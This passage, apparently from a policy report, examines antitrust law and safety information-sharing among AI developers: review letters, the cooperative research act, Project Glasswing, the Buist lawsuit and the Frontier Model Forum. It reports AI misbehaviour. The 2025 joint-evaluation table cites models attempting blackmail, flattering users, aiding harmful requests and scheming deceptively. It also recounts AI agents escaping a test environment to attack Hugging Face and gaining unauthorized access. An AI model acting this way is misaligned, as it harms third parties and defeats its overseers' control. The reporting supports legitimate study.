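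The letter applies only to the companies that joined the request and the conduct they described. The department keeps the right to sue later if the public interest requires it. But it says in its rules that it has never brought criminal charges over conduct that a company had fully disclosed in a request. It publishes the request and its answer, and later publishes the supporting documents unless the company shows that they should stay confidential. AI developers could describe the kinds of flaws they plan to report to one another without listing any actual flaws.

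In October 2000, the DOJ answered such a request from the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit whose members include power companies. The members wanted to share good security practices and warn one another about weaknesses in the computer systems that control power plants and grids. They promised to limit the exchange to physical security and cybersecurity and not to discuss prices, purchasing or future products. The DOJ said it did not intend to challenge the plan, and the agencies cited its letter in their 2014 statement.

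AI developers could adopt most of these terms, but they would have trouble with the promise about future products. A developer often discovers dangerous behavior before it releases a model, when a warning would help its rivals most. It could describe the behavior and the failed safeguard without giving the model's name, size or release date. The rivals would still learn that it had built a model capable of such behavior, and the developer should disclose this in its request to the DOJ.

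A letter could also help with urgent warnings, even though the procedure is slow. The Frontier Model Forum could ask once for a review of its rules for incident reports, and engineers who followed the approved rules would not need a new letter for each flaw. The agencies can also choose to move faster. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they promised to answer requests about public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information. In April 2020, the DOJ cleared a plan by five medical distributors to work with the government on supplies of masks and gloves.

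By mid-September 2026, no AI developer had even asked Woodward for a meeting. This is some evidence that antitrust law worried them less than supporters of a safe harbor claim. OpenAI's top lobbyist had also just said that the company needed no waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. But a company may also have good reason not to ask, because it would have to disclose its plan and an unfavorable answer would leave it worse off than if it had not asked.

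Companies approached federal regulators soon afterward, Koenig reported, but they wanted a broad exemption, which a business review letter cannot provide. In November, members of the Chamber's panel were still recommending review letters, and one asked for "prompt (!)" responses. Another called a letter well suited to the issue but wished they had more confidence in the current agencies.

### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

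The government uses guidance and review letters to tell companies what it intends to do, but the National Cooperative Research and Production Act also binds the courts. Congress passed the act in 1984 for joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. It covers experiments, testing, and the collection, exchange and analysis of research information, so a joint project on detecting deception in AI models would probably qualify.

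The act protects a research venture by requiring courts to judge its contracts under the rule of reason, whether or not the members have told the government about the venture. If the members also notify the DOJ and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a plaintiff who sues over the conduct they described can recover only its actual loss, with interest and legal costs. This limit also applies to state antitrust claims. The defendants can recover their attorneys' fees if the lawsuit was frivolous or brought in bad faith.

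The limit on damages can change a cautious lawyer's advice. Take the developer that would gain $500,000 from an exchange of incident reports and faces a 2 percent chance of a lawsuit costing $50 million. Suppose that cost consists of $45 million in damages, which is triple the actual loss of $15 million, and $5 million in legal fees. With a notification in place, damages would be limited to the actual loss, so the lawsuit would cost $20 million. The expected cost would fall from $1 million to $400,000, less than the developer would gain.

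The act does not protect members of a venture when they exchange information about costs, prices, sales or marketing, unless the venture reasonably requires it. It also generally does not protect agreements that restrict members' sales of other products or their separate research. A promise not to train a larger model would therefore almost certainly fall outside the act.

The rule on costs is more sensible than the flat exclusion in the Banks-Schiff bill. Under the rule, two developers studying a filter could tell each other how much the filter adds to the cost of an answer, if the study reasonably required it.

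Incident reports fit less naturally than joint experiments. Developers could sign a standing contract to collect and analyze reports of dangerous behavior, and notify the agencies once. A warning sent under that contract would have a better claim to protection than an informal phone call between two engineers. A court might still ask whether the developers were doing research or just passing on news, so they would be wise to study the causes of the incidents together.

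The government publishes the members' names and the venture's general purpose, but not its findings. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems, has filed under the act. It began by measuring how fast computers run AI models and later added safety tests. MLCommons is a useful precedent for joint work on evaluations, but less so for confidential reports about flaws, because it publishes its results.

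Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that the act gives only partial protection. Even for research, a plaintiff can still sue, and the members may still have to pay for lawyers and hand over documents. But Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, and that several existing options offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

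### Private lawsuits and future administrations

The main objection to relying on existing law is that the agencies can promise only that they themselves will not sue. States do not have to follow the DOJ. In 2026, the department settled its monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, but a group of states continued the lawsuit and won a jury verdict in April. Private plaintiffs can also sue, whatever the agencies decide. Subscribers have already sued four developers over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

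Defenders of existing law can reply that a lawsuit over an ordinary safety exchange would be weak. A private plaintiff seeking damages must have suffered a loss caused by reduced competition. If one developer shows another how to keep a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, subscribers to both services pay the same price for a safer product, so they have no damages for a court to treble.

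Guidance can also help a defendant in court. Mondaq notes that judges may find it persuasive in private lawsuits and in cases brought by states. A judge deciding whether incident reports harm competition would probably be interested in the view of the two agencies that study the question most. For research that fits the cooperative research act, developers can also limit their damages without anyone's permission.

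This answers the fear of losing a lawsuit better than the fear of having to fight one. A plaintiff might claim that safety meetings were a cover for discussions about release dates. If the complaint were detailed enough to survive a motion to dismiss, the developers would have to search years of messages for evidence. The Banks-Schiff bill would not spare them much of this expense either.

A new administration can also change the DOJ's position. In 2015, the department sent a letter to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which writes technical standards, saying it would not challenge the institute's new policy on patents. In 2020, under different leadership, the department published a supplement that criticized the policy and the way others had used the letter. It did not sue the institute, but it no longer supported the policy. The Antitrust Division's leadership has been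 even less stable recently. Gail Slater left after less than a year, Assefi replaced her, and Woodward had replaced Assefi by the end of June.

Such a reversal would not make earlier safety exchanges illegal, because their legality depends on the Sherman Act, not the guidance. A developer could stop sharing when the agencies withdrew their support, and it would face little risk over past exchanges that had not harmed competition. A reversal would do more harm to projects that take years to produce benefits, such as a shared testing laboratory, because a developer deciding whether to build one would want to know that the law will be the same in 2032.

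One of the Chamber's panelists considered this flexibility an advantage because the agencies can amend or withdraw outdated guidance, while Congress might leave a bad exemption in place for decades. That is a sensible argument in an industry that changes as quickly as AI, but it is less persuasive to companies that saw the agencies withdraw the 2000 guidelines and then go almost two years without replacing them.

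## The case that safety exchanges between dominant developers threaten competition

Kanter and Woodward expect enforcers to be able to tell legitimate safety work from collusion. Other critics of an exemption are less confident, and think a few dominant companies could use safety talks to weaken competition even if every agenda item concerned safety. In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the large developers' request for an exemption a ruse.

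The critics start from the industry's concentration. Narechania and Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that the boom in AI applications is misleading, because a small, entrenched oligopoly controls the technologies the applications run on. Courts are most wary of information exchanges in concentrated markets.

Some of these companies also own stakes in their rivals. The newsletter aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at roughly 27 percent. If OpenAI takes a dollar of profit from Microsoft's own AI products, Microsoft recovers about 27 cents through its stake, so it has less reason to compete for the customer. Ties like these weaken competition even if rivals never meet, and regular private meetings could weaken it further.

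### How safety standards could keep rivals out

Developers that compare evaluation results will eventually want a common test with a passing score. As aicentral points out, a company that helps set the score can influence when a competitor's model passes.

Suppose four large developers recommend that a model should still refuse questions about nerve agents after an outsider has tried to retrain it. They can meet this standard because they keep their models on their own servers, but a company that lets anyone download its model probably can't. If cloud providers and insurers insist on the standard, that company will lose customers, although nobody agreed to exclude it. Such cases are hard to judge because the standard might also be a good one. This danger is still a prediction, since aicentral gives no example of a shared threshold blocking a rival's model.

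The cost of compliance could also favor large companies. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a partisan opinion column, argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of outside audits and a start-up cannot. A $2 million audit would take 0.02 percent of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 20 percent at one that earns $10 million. The column mainly concerns rules that Congress might impose, but a private standard would have the same effect if customers demanded it. The column also quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, who told the developers to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel".

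Ferguson is suspicious of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together because he fears the same barriers to entry. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" cannot write the rules for AI, according to The Indian Express. Gomez has a commercial interest, but he runs the kind of company that a standard written by larger rivals could hurt.

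These objections apply much more to joint standards than to shared information. When Google tells Anthropic about a flaw, a start-up loses only if Anthropic can fix its model and the start-up never hears of the flaw. The critics therefore have a good case for open membership, but a weaker one against sharing.

### How sharing could slow improvement

Safety talks could also reveal a competitor's plans. Suppose one developer intends to release a model in March because it expects a rival to release one in April. At a safety meeting, it learns that the rival's model has failed a deception test and needs months of retraining. The first developer can now wait until June, leaving its customers with the older model for three more months, even though neither company has promised anything. It might spend the extra time on testing, so people worried about AI risks could welcome a delay that an antitrust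 lawyer would count as harm.

Sharing can also reduce the reward for research. A developer that invents a better safeguard can advertise a safer product until its rivals catch up. If it must give them the method within days, it loses that advantage, and the research is harder to justify to investors.

This objection is strongest for safeguards that customers will pay for, such as one that stops an AI agent from deleting a company's files, and weaker for safeguards that mostly protect other people. A law firm, for example, will not pay much more for a chatbot that refuses to explain nerve agents. A developer therefore gives up little revenue by sharing such a safeguard, and the public gains a lot if every developer adopts it.

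But the same lack of revenue gives developers a reason to agree with one another not to spend much on such safeguards. The U.S. government once accused carmakers of making that kind of agreement about pollution.

### The carmakers' case of 1969

In January 1969 the DOJ sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and its four largest members, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. The complaint in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* alleged that since 1953 the companies had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. They had presented their work as a joint effort against smog, and in 1955 they had agreed to share patents on the equipment royalty-free. The government said they had also agreed that no company would try to gain an advantage by installing a device first.

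The government alleged that in 1961 the companies agreed to wait until at least 1963 before fitting cars sold outside California with a device that returned crankcase fumes to the engine. It also alleged that in early 1964 they agreed to tell California that they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 models, although they could have done so a year earlier. That June, California approved four devices from outside suppliers, which triggered a state requirement for exhaust controls on the 1966 models. The carmakers then met the requirement with their own equipment.

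The case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The carmakers admitted nothing, and no court decided whether they had conspired as the government alleged. The decree barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and from exchanging unpublished technical information about those controls. It also required them to license the pooled patents to anyone without royalties, and it restricted joint statements to regulators about emissions. Several cities and states objected to the settlement, partly because a government victory at trial would have helped their own claims for damages.

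Each carmaker in the case would have preferred that nobody install pollution controls, because they cost money and a driver who bought a cleaner car got almost none of the benefit. AI developers have a similar reason to avoid costly safeguards that protect strangers. Four developers could meet to discuss monitoring dangerous requests, conclude that it was too expensive for now, and tell Congress together that it was not yet practical. Each would save money, and none would lose customers to a more careful rival. The European Commission's case against carmakers that limited their exhaust cleaning shows that this danger continued after the 1960s.

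The parallel is weaker for an exchange that leaves each developer free to act, because the complaint alleged that the carmakers agreed, during joint research, on when to install equipment. If one AI developer explains a working filter and a rival installs it the next day, the exchange has sped up the adoption of a safeguard. The parallel with a pacing agreement is also loose, because the carmakers allegedly delayed the safety equipment itself, while developers that agreed to pace their work would delay more capable models to give safety work time to catch up.

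California regulators could see that the carmakers' timetable was too slow because independent companies had built four devices that worked. If the leading AI developers told Congress that a safeguard was impossible, lawmakers would likewise need independent researchers or smaller developers to check the claim. An exchange that excluded them would make such a check harder.

### Project Glasswing

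Madhavi Singh makes the exclusion argument about Anthropic's Project Glasswing in an April 2026 analysis for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software and carry out a cyberattack on its own. According to Singh, it identified thousands of flaws in a single day, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It formed Project Glasswing, a consortium whose members received exclusive access to a preview version.

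The consortium had more than 40 members that maintain critical internet infrastructure, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. Members may use the model only to find and fix vulnerabilities, and they share sensitive technical information and best practices with one another. OpenAI, Meta, Oracle and many smaller security companies were not members. Singh writes that it was unclear how anyone had decided which companies operate critical infrastructure.

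Singh argues that a court could treat the arrangement as a concerted refusal to deal (a group boycott), in which companies jointly deny a rival something it needs. Google can use Mythos to repair its browser while the makers of competing browsers wait. When the model, or one like it, becomes public, attackers will find more unrepaired flaws in the competitors' products, and customers may switch to Google. CrowdStrike could gain a similar lead over smaller security companies. She also thinks that private exchanges among 40 powerful companies could lead them to align their market behavior.

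Anthropic restricted access because malicious users could use the model to attack critical infrastructure. This is a serious reply, because defenders and attackers can use the same ability to find flaws, and every additional user might misuse the model or have their password stolen. A short period of restricted access lets defenders repair widely used software before attackers can search it for flaws with an equally capable model. Those repairs benefit the public even if Google benefits too.

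Singh is skeptical of such warnings. She notes that OpenAI first held back its GPT-2 model as possibly too dangerous, then released it without the large harms it had feared. She adds that some critics consider the secrecy around Mythos a marketing gimmick. Events since April have made it harder to dismiss the danger of models that can hack, though they do not prove anything about Mythos. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an internal OpenAI model, escaped from a test environment in July, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

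The boycott theory also requires an agreement to exclude someone. If Anthropic picked the members by itself, there was no such agreement, and a company may generally choose its own customers. A plaintiff would have a stronger case with evidence that Google or CrowdStrike had asked Anthropic to leave out a competitor. The members also include a bank and a maker of network equipment, which do not compete with each other in the usual sense.

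Even a joint decision to exclude someone is not always illegal per se. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule to a buying cooperative that had expelled a member, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for competition. Glasswing's exclusive access to Mythos might meet the second condition, but only while no comparable model is available, so the exclusion theory is plausible but unproven.

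Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing its criteria for membership and admitting any company that met them. A small browser maker with good security would then have the same chance as Google to repair its product. Singh recommends that the consortium ask the DOJ for a business review. The review could cover how long the exclusive access should last and how members keep what they learn out of their commercial products.

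Glasswing is only partly a safety exchange between competing AI developers, since most of the members named in the analysis are better known as users or suppliers of AI. It is still relevant to an exchange such as the Frontier Model Forum because it shows that the benefits of membership can be large enough to disadvantage everyone outside.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent a nationwide class of subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini. In a single count under Section 1, they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of their models, which they consider an agreement to restrict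 output and quality.

Most of the alleged agreement took place in public. The complaint treats Amodei's September 12 essay as a proposal and his rivals' replies as acceptance (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Within about an hour, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and committed his company to the first step of Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward.

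The complaint also alleges private contacts. It says that executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement in July about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since. On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the three companies had been working together for several weeks.

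In their complaint, quoted by CBS News, the plaintiffs argue that antitrust law does not let rivals "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case of 1978. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs accept that safety may require slower development but call Amodei's plan a shortcut that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

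The claimed harm is unusual because no price went up. The plaintiffs say subscribers pay for a steady stream of improvements as well as today's model. If improvements slow and the price stays the same, subscribers get less for their money. The plaintiffs call this loss a quality-adjusted overcharge. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and a slowdown makes it worth 5 percent less. Each subscriber loses $12 a year, or $36 once a court trebles the damages. Few people would sue over $36, but ten million subscribers suing together could claim $360 million.

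The plaintiffs' most obvious problem is timing. They sued six days after the essay and, as Levine notes, concede that the agreement has not yet affected products, because models take months to develop. They argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives, and they ask for an injunction as well as damages. An injunction fits their theory better than damages because a court can order one to prevent future harm.

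Proving the size of the harm would be difficult even with more time. An expert would have to estimate how good the models would have become without an agreement, in an industry where progress is uneven. Some slowdowns also have causes other than an agreement. Holland & Knight reports that OpenAI paused part of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, and a company that stops to repair its own safeguards is not carrying out an agreement with its rivals.

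The evidence of an agreement is mixed. Since 2007, the Supreme Court has required complaints to include facts suggesting an agreement, beyond similar behavior. The *Buist* plaintiffs have such facts, because executives declared in public that they agree with one another, which is rare in price-fixing cases. But a person can agree with an essay without promising to follow it. Altman committed specifically to Amodei's first step, letting independent evaluators work inside each company, and that placed no limit on how fast OpenAI would train its models. The claim against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because the July statement and Lehane's confirmation both concerned the other three companies.

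The executives' remarks about an exemption could help either side. Amodei's request for a waiver suggests he did not think the companies could yet coordinate freely. According to Fortune, Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. The plaintiffs can present the reply as a decision to go ahead with a slowdown, while OpenAI can say Altman meant ordinary safety work.

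The complaint offers the talks that Lehane confirmed as evidence of a slowdown, and this is the part of the case that matters most for safety exchanges. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, however, Bloomberg reported that the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety and not a broader agreement to slow development. If a court accepts the complaint's inference, company lawyers will have a concrete reason to keep engineers away from rivals. A ruling rejecting it would be more useful to developers than most guidance.

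SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and send its part to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the company (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published November 16). That decision was procedural and did not address whether the companies agreed to anything. The first case conference was set for December 23.

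### Safety talks without an exemption

Critics can oppose an exemption without opposing talks. Hanley and Rao want developers' safety talks to have a structure until "real leadership" arrives in Washington, so they treat private talks as temporary. Narechania and Sitaraman also look to the government, and they think rules set in advance are likely to work better than antitrust enforcement after harm has occurred. Such rules would leave less for rivals to settle among themselves.

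Safety exchanges could use a structure that already exists in other industries, the information sharing and analysis center. Singh points to plans for an AI version, through which companies would share information about security threats under the supervision of the Department of Homeland Security. Such a center could receive an incident report from one developer, remove the model's name, size and planned release date, and send the rest to every developer with a similar system. Start-ups would get the warning at the same time as Google, and no developer would learn from it when a rival planned to launch.

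A supervised exchange would not protect its members from every lawsuit. In the 1940 gasoline case, the Supreme Court wrote that tacit approval from government officials would not have given the oil companies immunity. But supervision would make it harder for members to discuss launches or output in the name of safety, and minutes kept by an official would help honest participants defend themselves. Mondaq advises companies to keep making decisions independently and to consider whom their collaboration might exclude. They can do both without waiting for a new center.

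A list of unrepaired flaws is more likely to leak from an exchange with 200 members than from one with four. An exchange could reduce this risk by reporting each flaw first to the developers whose models have it, whatever their size, and to the other members after the repair. Companies using safety to protect their position would have little reason to adopt this rule, because a small developer with a vulnerable model would learn of the flaw before a large developer without it.

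## What developers have shared since 2023, and whether the law held them back

Supporters of an exemption believe that antitrust fears stop developers from sharing safety information even when courts would allow it. Developers' conduct since 2023 is a partial test of this claim. They now share much more than they did then, but they might have shared even more, or sooner, if the law had been clearer. The increase alone therefore doesn't show whether antitrust fears held them back.

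### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The four founders set up the forum in July 2023 and asked it to create secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. For the first twenty months, members had no formal agreement on what they could tell one another. The forum experimented with briefings based on what members published. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), the forum helped alert researchers at the other companies.

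All the members signed an agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the forum had spent about a year with members' technical experts and lawyers, defining what the companies could share and arranging legal protections. Sharing is voluntary, only members can take part, and the agreement covers three kinds of information:

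- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data
- threats, such as the methods of hackers who try to break into a model or manipulate it
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, attack computer networks or act on its own

Capabilities of concern are the most sensitive of these under antitrust law, because they can reveal a developer's next product. The members still included such reports, so their lawyers did not exclude everything of commercial interest. But the forum describes the scope as narrow, and it focuses on national security and public safety rather than harms such as biased hiring software.

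In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are questions that a vaccine researcher and a terrorist might both ask. The forum said its arrangements protected intellectual property and ensured compliance with antitrust law. But the update gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often members share information.

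By June 2026 the forum had six members, Amazon and Meta having joined the founders. SpaceXAI and smaller developers had not joined. The forum planned a trial of sharing with nonmembers, starting with other leading AI companies.

### The joint evaluation of 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous or unwanted behavior. Each company ran its own internal tests on the other's models through the interface that paying software developers use. Both switched off some filters outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. They exchanged results privately to catch misunderstandings, then published separate reports on August 27.

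Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's most labor-intensive method. In thousands of simulated conversations, a version of Claude played users and invented situations to tempt the other model into misbehaving. Another copy of Claude scored the results, and the researchers read some of the conversations themselves.

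| Behavior tested | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping users do harm | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated, including with requests about drugs and terrorist attacks; o3 was more cautious |
| Flattering users or agreeing too readily | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had some trouble, including Anthropic's own |
| Blackmail in an invented scenario | Anthropic | o3 tried it in 9 percent of runs, o4-mini in 1 percent |
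| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Inventing facts | OpenAI | The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time; o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more errors |
| Deceptive scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Neither company claimed that its comparisons were precise. For example, Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors when using them in about 6 percent of conversations. The exercise still produced findings unflattering to both companies, and customers could read them.

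The companies tested only released models. Felstead suggests that they may have feared regulators would look harder at work on unreleased ones, but he cites no evidence. Bowman and colleagues give more ordinary reasons for leaving out two models. GPT-5 was not yet available, and Anthropic's tools did not work well with the interface for o3-pro, a more powerful version of o3. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold GPT-5, since early access would have given Anthropic a preview of the model before its launch in early August.

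Anthropic expected joint exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing because they take a lot of organizing. It thought developers could reach more people by publishing their tests for anyone to use. An antitrust exemption would not make joint exercises easier to organize.

### Sharing information about distillation

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* described the exchange more broadly, as sharing ways to prevent such copying.

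Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, gave a more limited account in testimony quoted by Just Security. He said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), submitted to a House subcommittee that June, he asked the government to explain what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said clarity about distillation would be especially valuable.

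Meserole's account is the best available evidence that antitrust law has held back a safety exchange, because he runs the channel and identified a specific conversation that had not taken place. Other explanations fit this case poorly. Developers have a commercial reason to fight distillation together, and having a model copied is less embarrassing than having one attack a stranger's computers.

He is not a neutral witness, because the forum's members would benefit from more legal protection, though the forum has a policy against lobbying. The members' lawyers may also have been partly right, since an agreement to block the same accounts might be a boycott, in which case the obstacle would be the law itself rather than uncertainty about it. But the members had avoided even discussing countermeasures, which seems to go further than the law requires, because their engineers can compare ways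 to spot and slow suspicious traffic without agreeing on which customers to refuse.

### How news of the Hugging Face attack reached rivals

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example of how developers learn about one another's accidents. OpenAI's models escaped while the company was testing their hacking ability with safeguards removed. Hugging Face contained the intrusion by July 16, before it knew whose models were responsible, according to jitendra.co's *Anthropic Urges AI Safety Standards After OpenAI Models Hacked Hugging Face*.

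Hugging Face announced the attack publicly, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Anthropic then reported incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. The models had internet access because someone had given it to them by mistake, not because they had broken out of a closed environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

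OpenAI's competitors learned from the public announcements that a model under test could reach the internet and attack a real company, which was the most important fact. Any developer could then check its own test environments. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic's, which came later, but Anthropic could also have been reviewing its tests already.

A public announcement carries little antitrust risk because customers and small developers can read it too, but it has to leave out details that would help an attacker, which a private report can include. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI also sent the other members a private report, because the forum keeps its channel confidential.

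If OpenAI did not warn other developers privately, antitrust law is an unlikely reason. The agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats fits a report about a break-in fairly well, and the forum's agreement covers both the flaw and the dangerous ability. Embarrassment or fear of lawsuits would be a better explanation. OpenAI also had less choice than usual about going public, because its victim had already done so. The case is therefore weak evidence of how developers handle near misses with no outside victim, the incidents for which a private exchange matters most.

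### The September talks

On September 15, 2026, Lehane confirmed OpenAI's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind and compared them to safety cooperation among airlines, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Airlines, however, exchange much of their safety data through programs that federal agencies help run. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that the AI companies were working on an industry standards body, and that Altman told his staff they would have to create it without relying on the U.S. government to lead.

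At that point, the companies had published no joint statement of the talks' scope or aims, and had not said whether they would exchange test results (Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). The talks show that the three rivals were willing to meet, but not that any of them had yet shared anything useful with the others.

Lehane also said that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver. His statement is weak evidence against the claim that uncertainty deters developers, because a company already in talks with its rivals could hardly say anything else. Admitting that it needed a waiver would suggest that it thought the talks were illegal. The *Buist* lawsuit, filed three days later, shows the risk of discussing a waiver in public. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs treat the executives' remarks about a waiver as proof that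 the companies knew they were coordinating.

OpenAI's decision to hold the talks is better evidence of whether the law held developers back than its opinion of the law. Anthropic's decision is stronger evidence, because Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver, yet his company was talking to its rivals without one. Legal doubt did not keep Anthropic out of the talks, although it may have limited what its staff were willing to discuss.

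### What the growth in sharing proves

The forum's members signed their agreement three months after the agencies withdrew the 2000 collaboration guidelines. The joint evaluation, the exchange on distillation and the September talks all followed. If developers had depended heavily on the guidelines, losing them should have made developers more cautious. But the members had negotiated most of the agreement while the guidelines were still in effect, and they may have been too close to signing to stop.

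Sharing also became more valuable in these years, because models grew more dangerous and distillation more common. In the earlier example, a developer's lawyer put the expected cost of a lawsuit at $1 million and turned down an exchange worth $500,000. If a year later the same exchange is worth $3 million, the lawyer will approve it even though the legal risk has not changed, but will still turn down any exchange worth less than $1 million. Total sharing can therefore grow while the law continues to block many less valuable exchanges, such as routine warnings about minor flaws.

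The evidence that the law held developers back is also incomplete. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to clarify the law, which shows that it was uncertain but not that it had given up any particular exchange. It signed the forum's agreement and tested OpenAI's models without getting the clarification it wanted. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, but it also didn't say which exchanges their absence had prevented.

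Schnabel and Crane's off-the-record evidence includes employees who blamed company lawyers. These employees know more than outsiders do, but they may not always know their employer's real reason, because an executive who doesn't want to help a rival can blame the lawyers. The Institute for Law & AI predicted that cautious lawyers would allow little contact between ordinary employees. That was at least too sweeping, since researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic worked together within about a year of the prediction.

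Schnabel and Crane call antitrust fears "a central factor" in deterring cooperation. Meserole's testimony supports this for joint action against distillation. The record suggests that antitrust law slowed or limited developers' sharing of jailbreaks, tests of released models and public incident reports, but did not stop it.

### Other reasons not to share

Trade secrets explain some of the gaps at least as well as antitrust law does. In the joint evaluation, Anthropic could not use tests that required access to a model's private reasoning, the text it produces while working out an answer. A competitor could train its own model on that text, so a developer has good reason to hide it regardless of antitrust law. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies must not use intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold information about risks. She was discussing sharing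 with governments and the public, but companies have even more reason to keep secrets from competitors.

Rivalry can end cooperation that has already begun. After the joint evaluation, Anthropic cut off a separate OpenAI team's access to its models, claiming the team had used Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the evaluation, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study* (2025). Even so, a company that suspects a rival of misusing ordinary access will be reluctant to grant it special access for safety tests.

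Developers also face legal risks outside antitrust law. Holland & Knight lists trade secrets, liability, export controls and state AI laws among the risks of pacing agreements, and several of these also apply to safety exchanges. A detailed report on how a model helped design a weapon might fall under export controls if a foreign engineer at another company could read it. Meserole also asked for clarity about when the government might have to disclose what companies tell it voluntarily. The Banks-Schiff bill would do little about these risks because it deals with antitrust law.

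A company lawyer worried about Section 1 of the Sherman Act would rather publish a safety finding than tell it to three rivals in private, while one worried about reputation, or about lawsuits from people an AI agent has harmed, would prefer the private channel. Developers published the joint evaluation and the July incidents, but they exchange jailbreaks in confidence through the forum, partly because publishing a jailbreak helps attackers.

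Concern about leaks and the cost of running a larger group are also more plausible reasons for the forum's small membership than antitrust fears. A group of six large companies is easier to attack as an exclusive club than one that admits start-ups, so a cautious lawyer would have some reason to recommend wider membership.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

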